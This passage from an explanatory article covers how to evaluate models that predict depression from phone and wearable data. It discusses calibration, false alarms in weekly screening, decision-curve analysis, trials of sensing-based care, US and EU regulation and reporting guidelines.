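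A rate of 40% measured in 20 people has a confidence interval from about 22% to 61%, so the team needs enough cases in each group. Measuring a recall of 80% to within 10 points takes about 61 people with the condition. If one person in ten has it, the team must recruit about 610 people from each subgroup. When this is impractical, the team should report the counts and state that performance in the group remains uncertain, rather than leave the group out.

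**4. Adjusting the system to local data.** After recording how the frozen system performs, the team can try to improve it. If the model still ranks people well, setting a new threshold on local data may be enough, and this needs relatively few labels. If it doesn't, the team will need local examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or different sensors. Xu and colleagues suggest collecting a new user's data for the first few weeks and then tuning the model to that person, although the user would have to answer extra questionnaires.

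The team makes these changes with data from one group of local people and tests the adjusted model on another group. If the area under the curve rises from 0.61 to 0.70 after adjustment with 200 labelled cases, the report should give both figures and the number of labels. Another clinic can then see what performance to expect before adjustment and how much work the improvement would take.

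## Judging whether a model is fit for clinical use

A model can pass an external test and still not help anyone, because a prediction has no effect until someone acts on it. An evaluator therefore has to know who will see the output, what that person will do next and what harm a wrong output would cause. Regulators call this the intended use.

Papers often leave the intended use vague. Wu and colleagues write that the systems in their benchmark would give users feedback between clinical visits, but their ethics statement describes the systems as tools to support clinical decisions. A clinician can check a stress score of 4 against the patient's history, but a user at home has no clinician to ask. Wu and colleagues warn that uncalibrated profiling could cause false reassurance or needless anxiety.

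### Three uses of the same prediction

Suppose a model flags the person in the invented record, who slept less and stayed home more in the second week. The flag could serve three purposes:

| | Screening students | Monitoring a diagnosed patient | Preparing an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | A counselling service | A nurse, the patient or both | The clinician |
| Next step | A call or an assessment | Earlier contact, perhaps a change of treatment | A question to the patient |
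| Cost of a miss | Nobody contacts a student who needs help | A relapse goes untreated for longer | The clinician relies on the patient's account, as before |
| Cost of a false alarm | Worry, and staff time taken from others | An unnecessary call, and less trust in the next alarm | A few minutes of the appointment |
| What to measure first | False alarms per student per term | Relapses found, and how early | Whether appointments lead to better decisions |

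Missing a relapse can harm the patient by delaying treatment. *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression* reports that many patients seek help only once their symptoms are severe or have lasted a long time, and then often have to join a waiting list. Recovery rates fall if treatment does not start within the first few months of an episode. An early warning could shorten this delay, but only if the clinic has an appointment available.

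The benefit also depends on how quickly someone reads the warning. In a trial for people with bipolar disorder, described in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*, a nurse reviewed the data two or three times a week, or more often for some patients. Even if a model had updated every hour, its warnings would have gone unread until the nurse's next review. Frank, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized digital intervention for depression based on social rhythm principles*, left the question about suicidal thoughts out of their questionnaire because they could not respond to the answers fast enough in a remote study. A service that plans to flag severe cases first needs a way to respond to them in time.

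False alarms do the least harm in an appointment, where the patient can explain, for example, that a bad week was exam week. But a confidently worded, wrong summary could still mislead the clinician. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts rated the narratives without using them in an appointment, so the ratings do not show whether the narratives would improve one.

### False alarms in weekly screening

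A specificity of 0.84, about what GPT-4o achieved on GLOBEM, means that one check wrongly flags 16% of unaffected people. If a university checks everyone weekly for ten weeks and the errors are independent from week to week, the chance that an unaffected student gets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Of 950 unaffected students, about 784 would receive at least one false alarm during the term. The counselling service would have to handle about 1,520 false alarms in total, because some students would get several.

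The errors are unlikely to be independent. Successive windows overlap, so an unusual weekend can affect two of them. Some people also have habits that look like symptoms every week, such as working at night. The table shows how much this could matter, with the specificity held at 0.84:

| Pattern of errors in unaffected people | At least one false alarm in ten weeks | Average number per person |
|---|---|---|
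| Independent from week to week | 83% | 1.6 |
| After a false alarm, a 50% chance of another the next week | 66% | 1.6 |
| One person in ten flagged in 70% of weeks, the others in 10% | 69% | 1.6 |
| The same 16% of people flagged every week | 16% | 1.6 |

When false alarms are dependent, they affect fewer people, but the service's workload stays the same. In the last row, 152 students would each receive ten false alarms.

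A service could wait for two flags in a row before it acts. If errors were independent, only 19% of unaffected students would then have a false alarm in ten weeks. With the carry-over in the second row, 36% would, because one false flag is often followed by another. The rule also delays help by at least a week for students who are at risk.

Misses can depend on each other too. If errors were independent, a model with 70% recall would miss a student who stays unwell for three weeks in all three weekly checks only about 3% of the time. But if the model always misses the same 30% of people, perhaps because they keep up their routines when depressed, further checks will not find them. Since a GLOBEM study lasts ten weeks, an evaluator can count false alarms and misses per student instead of multiplying weekly rates.

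### Calibration

A service that acts above a certain risk needs probabilities it can take literally. A model is well calibrated if, among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% turn out to be at risk. To check this, the evaluator groups people by predicted risk and counts the cases in each group. These results for 1,000 students are invented:

| Predicted risk | Students | Expected at risk | Actually at risk | Observed rate |
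|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 28 | 4% |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 18 | 30% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 151 | 90 | 9% |

The model ranks the groups correctly by risk, so its area under the ROC curve could be high. But it overestimates the risk in every group, and the error in percentage points is largest in the highest-risk group, where it matters most to the person concerned. A counsellor who relied on a prediction of 90% would be wrong about two students in five.

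The evaluator can correct this by replacing each predicted risk with the observed rate, for example 90% with 60%. The evaluator has to derive the correction from one group of people and test it on another, because the observed rates are uncertain. With 24 cases among 40 students, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 45% to 74%. A model calibrated in a clinic will also tend to overestimate risk among students in general, since fewer of them are ill.

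Language models can state a probability in words, but evidence on how reliable these probabilities are is mixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models tended to be overconfident, mostly stating values between 80% and 100%. Both studies tested older models, mainly on questions with a known answer.

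Wu and colleagues leave calibration on sensing data to future work, so the probabilities a model states still need to be checked against labelled cases. The prompt should also specify what the probability refers to, because "90% confident" could mean a 90% chance that the person is at risk or a 90% chance that the model's answer of "no" is correct.

### Decision-curve analysis

Calibration errors matter most when they change what a service does. Decision-curve analysis measures this with net benefit, the score from the earlier example of phone calls and specialist assessments. For a threshold t and n people, it is

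net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose a service offers specialist assessments to students whose risk is at least 40%. Using the uncorrected probabilities, it would flag the lowest two rows of students in the table, a total of 100 people, of whom 42 are at risk. The net benefit is

42/1000 − 58/1000 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.003

This net benefit is equivalent to finding about three at-risk students per 1,000 with no false alarms. After correction, only the 40 students in the top group exceed the threshold, and the net benefit rises to 0.013. The service finds 18 fewer at-risk students but avoids 42 unnecessary assessments, which is the better result at this threshold.

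A decision curve repeats the calculation across all the thresholds that a service might reasonably choose. It compares the model with flagging everyone and flagging nobody, which always scores 0. Per 1,000 students, the values are:

| Threshold | Original probabilities | Corrected probabilities | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 36 | −11 |
| 20% | 3 | 28 | −138 |
| 40% | 3 | 13 | −517 |
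| 70% | −13 | 0 | −2,033 |

At 10%, the service flags the same students with or without the correction. At 70%, using the original probabilities does more harm than good, while with the corrected ones the service flags nobody.

The comparison should also include the cheapest realistic alternative, which is often a questionnaire. If "at risk" means major depression, a PHQ-2 cut-off of 3 with the accuracy that Levis and colleagues found would score about 50 at the 10% threshold, compared with the model's 36. At 20% it would score 31, slightly more than the corrected model. The sensing model would be better at 40%, where the questionnaire scores −26. A service that only makes phone calls would therefore do better to use the PHQ-2, provided students answer it.

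### The 2025 review of diagnosed depression

There is little evidence from patients to support clinical use, even for conventional models. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025) looked for studies published from 2012 to 2022 that used phone or wearable data to follow people diagnosed with depression for at least 12 weeks. Their broad search terms returned 12,997 articles, many of them unrelated. Only 49 reached full-text review, and 9 qualified.

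Only one of the nine studies distinguished between depressive states such as worsening, relapse and recovery. According to the review, it linked five aspects of sleep, including stability and quality, to worsening symptoms over the next two weeks. A link across a group does not establish that anyone could tell from a patient's sleep data whether that patient was relapsing.

Six studies reported that sensing data could predict episodes or symptom severity, and four gave accuracies between 81% and 91%. Some of these figures need checking. Amin and colleagues also list a recall of 98% and a specificity of 93% for the study with 91% accuracy. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it can't be lower than both on the same cases. They give another study's accuracy as 84% in the text and 77% in a table.

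Missing data may also have made the results look better. One study used only 950 of its 2,694 daily records because the rest lacked at least one feature. Another analysed only patients who had worn the device for at least 30 days, which left 54.5% of the original group. None of the nine studies tested whether predictions remained reliable over time.

The review's searches ended before researchers began testing language models on this kind of data, so its findings concern earlier methods. They are still a useful standard for language models, because data from the same sensors will have the same gaps.

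### When sensing data changed care

Only one of the nine studies gave patients feedback. *Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested an app for people with depression or bipolar disorder. A machine learning model forecast each patient's mood for the next three days, and the app showed the forecast as a face. The app also calculated health scores from heart rate, activity, sleep and light exposure. It gave advice, and it sent a text message when the average score fell too low.

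Cho and colleagues found that app users had 96.7% fewer depressive episodes over a year than a comparison group, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The effect is huge, but the evidence is weak because they did not randomise patients and analysed only the 10 app users and 33 others who had worn the device at least 60% of the time. The app users were on average 12 years older and had had more past episodes. Before adjustment the reduction was 60.7%, so the result depends heavily on a statistical model fitted to 43 people.

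The study also can't show that the forecasts helped. The text messages depended on the health scores, whose weights the researchers had set by judgement, and patients received the forecasts, scores and advice together. Testing the forecasts would require a comparison group that received everything except the forecasts.

In a 16-week randomised trial, Frank and colleagues compared 66 outpatients who used their app, Cue, with 67 whose phones only collected data. Cue used phone data to select a short piece of advice every two or three days, such as getting up at the same time at weekends. On the primary outcome, depression scores fell at about the same rate in both groups (p = 0.51). In a secondary analysis, scores fell by 1.5 points more in the Cue group between the first and last weeks (p = 0.04).

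Frank and colleagues replaced the questionnaires they had originally planned to use because scores on them hardly changed during the study. The results were more promising among the 28 patients who started with more severe depression, but that analysis was exploratory. Cue users also received lessons about daily routines, so the trial does not isolate the benefit of using sensor data to choose advice.

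In *Personalized machine learning guided intervention for optimizing lifestyle behaviors in depression*, Nan, Purpura and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for each participant from watch data and up to four mood and lifestyle reports a day. Health coaches used each model's most important predictors to choose whether that participant should work on sleep, exercise, diet or social contact. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 3.5 points among the 40 people who finished. The study had no control group, so some of them might have improved anyway, and weekly coaching could have helped regardless of its topic.

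That study used a language model only after the coaching was over. According to ScienceBlog's *Machine Learning Matched the Right Lifestyle Fix to Each Depressed Patient*, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same topic as the coaches in 92.5% of cases and a simple decision rule did so in 95%, a difference of one person out of 40. The comparison shows that software could imitate the coaches' choices, but not that those choices were the best or that a language model improved anyone's care.

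Giving data to clinicians has not clearly improved symptoms either. *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care* (Zandi, 2025) reports a trial in which clinicians received a summary of a patient's messages and social media use before each visit. It is a close test of using data from a patient's devices to prepare for an appointment, though it did not involve passive sensing of movement or sleep. Among 97 randomised patients, those whose clinicians had the summary talked about their online activity more often, but their depression scores were no better. The trial was designed to detect a medium-sized effect with about 100 patients, so it could easily have missed a small one.

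Two Danish trials tested monitoring after patients left hospital. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment on the rate and duration*, Tønning, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues (2021) gave patients with depression an app for reporting symptoms and a nurse who responded to the data. The trial of 120 patients found no effect on time to readmission or days in hospital, although app users reported higher levels of recovery. *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021) describes the companion trial for bipolar disorder and notes that two earlier monitoring trials were also negative. These trials relied largely on patients' own reports, so they are stronger evidence about monitoring with nurse support than about sensor-based prediction.

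Later projects have been small. A registry entry reproduced by PlainTrial describes DepWatch, which combines a phone app and a Fitbit to give clinicians weekly assessments. The study planned to enroll 22 participants, and its main outcome is whether clinicians find the assessments feasible and usable. An entry on Syfrah describes a trial that will compare a sensing app with no app for six months after discharge, with relapse as the outcome. In September 2026, *Wearable-Based Assessment for Relapse Prediction Following Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Depression* described a study that is still testing whether patients can be monitored this way.

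As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether a language model's predictions from phone or wearable data improve care. *Blocking the Reflection* reported in March 2026 that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had evaluated AI models for psychiatry prospectively in clinical settings. It does describe a trial in which Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with a waiting list. Therabot treats people through conversation, so this result is not evidence that a model can assess them from sensor data.

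### From stored records to a trial

A team can close this gap in stages, and each stage answers a question that the previous one could not:

| Stage | What happens | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model assesses stored records | Whether its predictions match the labels |
| Silent prospective test | The model runs on new data as they arrive, but nobody sees its output | Whether it works under real conditions |
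| Small supervised study | A few clinicians use the output | How people use it, and what goes wrong |
| Randomised trial | Some patients' care includes the model and others' does not | Whether patients benefit |
| Monitoring | The service keeps checking the model | Whether it continues to work after changes |

A silent test exposes problems that don't show up in stored datasets. A watch may upload Sunday's sleep data on Tuesday, after the model has made Monday's prediction. The completeness of the data can also vary widely. In Frank and colleagues' trial, the phones captured an average of 93% of the intended data, whereas in one study in Amin and colleagues' review, the Fitbit data were 32% complete.

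The team should save every prediction before it knows the outcome. It must also decide what to do if the hidden output suggests that someone is in danger. One solution is to give all participants a regular questionnaire whose answers can trigger help independently of the model.

Good results in a silent test do not guarantee better decisions, because clinicians may ignore the model or rely on it too much. *Blocking the Reflection* cites a study in which a decision-support system was correct on 92% of written cases, but clinicians who used it were correct on only 76%. They mostly kept to their first ideas. The supervised stage should therefore measure clinicians' accuracy with and without the model.

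The randomised trial would be more informative with three groups than with two. One group would receive usual care, one would complete a weekly questionnaire, and one would be monitored by the sensing model. The questionnaire and sensing groups would receive the same follow-up after a flag. If these two groups improved equally, the benefit would come from regular checks and follow-up, and the service could manage without collecting sensor data. The trial would need to be large, because detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5.

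Consent and harm need their own measurements. The team can count how many people decline to take part, switch off a sensor or withdraw. It can also compare anxiety after a false alarm with anxiety in similar people who had no false alarm, and record whether people put off seeking help after a reassuring result. Some monitoring trials already count harms. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* reports that a trial of an app for people with schizophrenia recorded 29 adverse events, 13 of them related to the app.

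Before switching to a new model version or prompt after release, the team can rerun its archived test, then run the old and new versions side by side on live data, with only the old version's output visible. Even a fall in specificity from 0.84 to 0.80 would add 38 false alarms a week among 950 unaffected students. The team should also recheck calibration regularly, since phones, students and routines change even if the model doesn't.

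### US and EU rules

A model's intended use largely determines which rules apply to it in both the United States and the European Union. Under US law, software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but the exemption does not cover software for patients or software that analyses patterns or signals from a device that measures the body. A model that uses heart-rate and movement data to detect depression would therefore probably need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

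An app that only encourages better sleep or stress management may avoid these requirements as a low-risk wellness product. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support in January 2026. Relabelling a depression detector as a wellness app would not exempt it if its output still indicated that users might be depressed.

The FDA's advisers discussed mental health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any. The FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a plan that specifies future updates to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes within an approved plan do not need a new application. A manufacturer that relies on a commercial language model could find it difficult to use such a plan, because the model's owner decides when to change or withdraw the model.

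EU law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least risk class IIa, which normally requires an assessment by an independent body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An AI device that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

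The EU's AI Act is a further obstacle to screening students. It bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted this exception narrowly, saying, for example, that it does not cover systems that detect burnout or depression in these settings. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a system that used only location and phone unlocks, so a university would need legal advice even before a pilot.

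According to *Blocking the Reflection*, no medical device for mental health contained a language model, and as of January 2026 only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, was classified as a medical device in the EU. Even an authorised model may not suit a particular service, because that depends on the service's patients, staff and threshold.

### What to report

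Three guidelines cover different stages of the evidence:

| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or evaluation of a language model in healthcare | Model version, prompts, data sources and dates, how people or software judged the output |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI system | How the team chose participants and split the data, the reference diagnosis, the threshold, results for different groups |
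| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of an AI system in live care | Intended use, how clinicians used the output, errors, harms, changes to the system during the study |

A retrospective test of a language model as a depression detector falls under two reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI. They overlap, but STARD-AI puts more emphasis on the reference diagnosis, the part that most needs explaining when a study relies on a short questionnaire. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI systems.

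A paper could follow a reporting guideline completely and still describe a model that is less accurate than a two-question form, but complete reporting lets a clinic find this out before it uses the model. DECIDE-AI is especially useful because it covers what accuracy studies leave out, such as how often clinicians disagreed with the model and what then happened to the patients.
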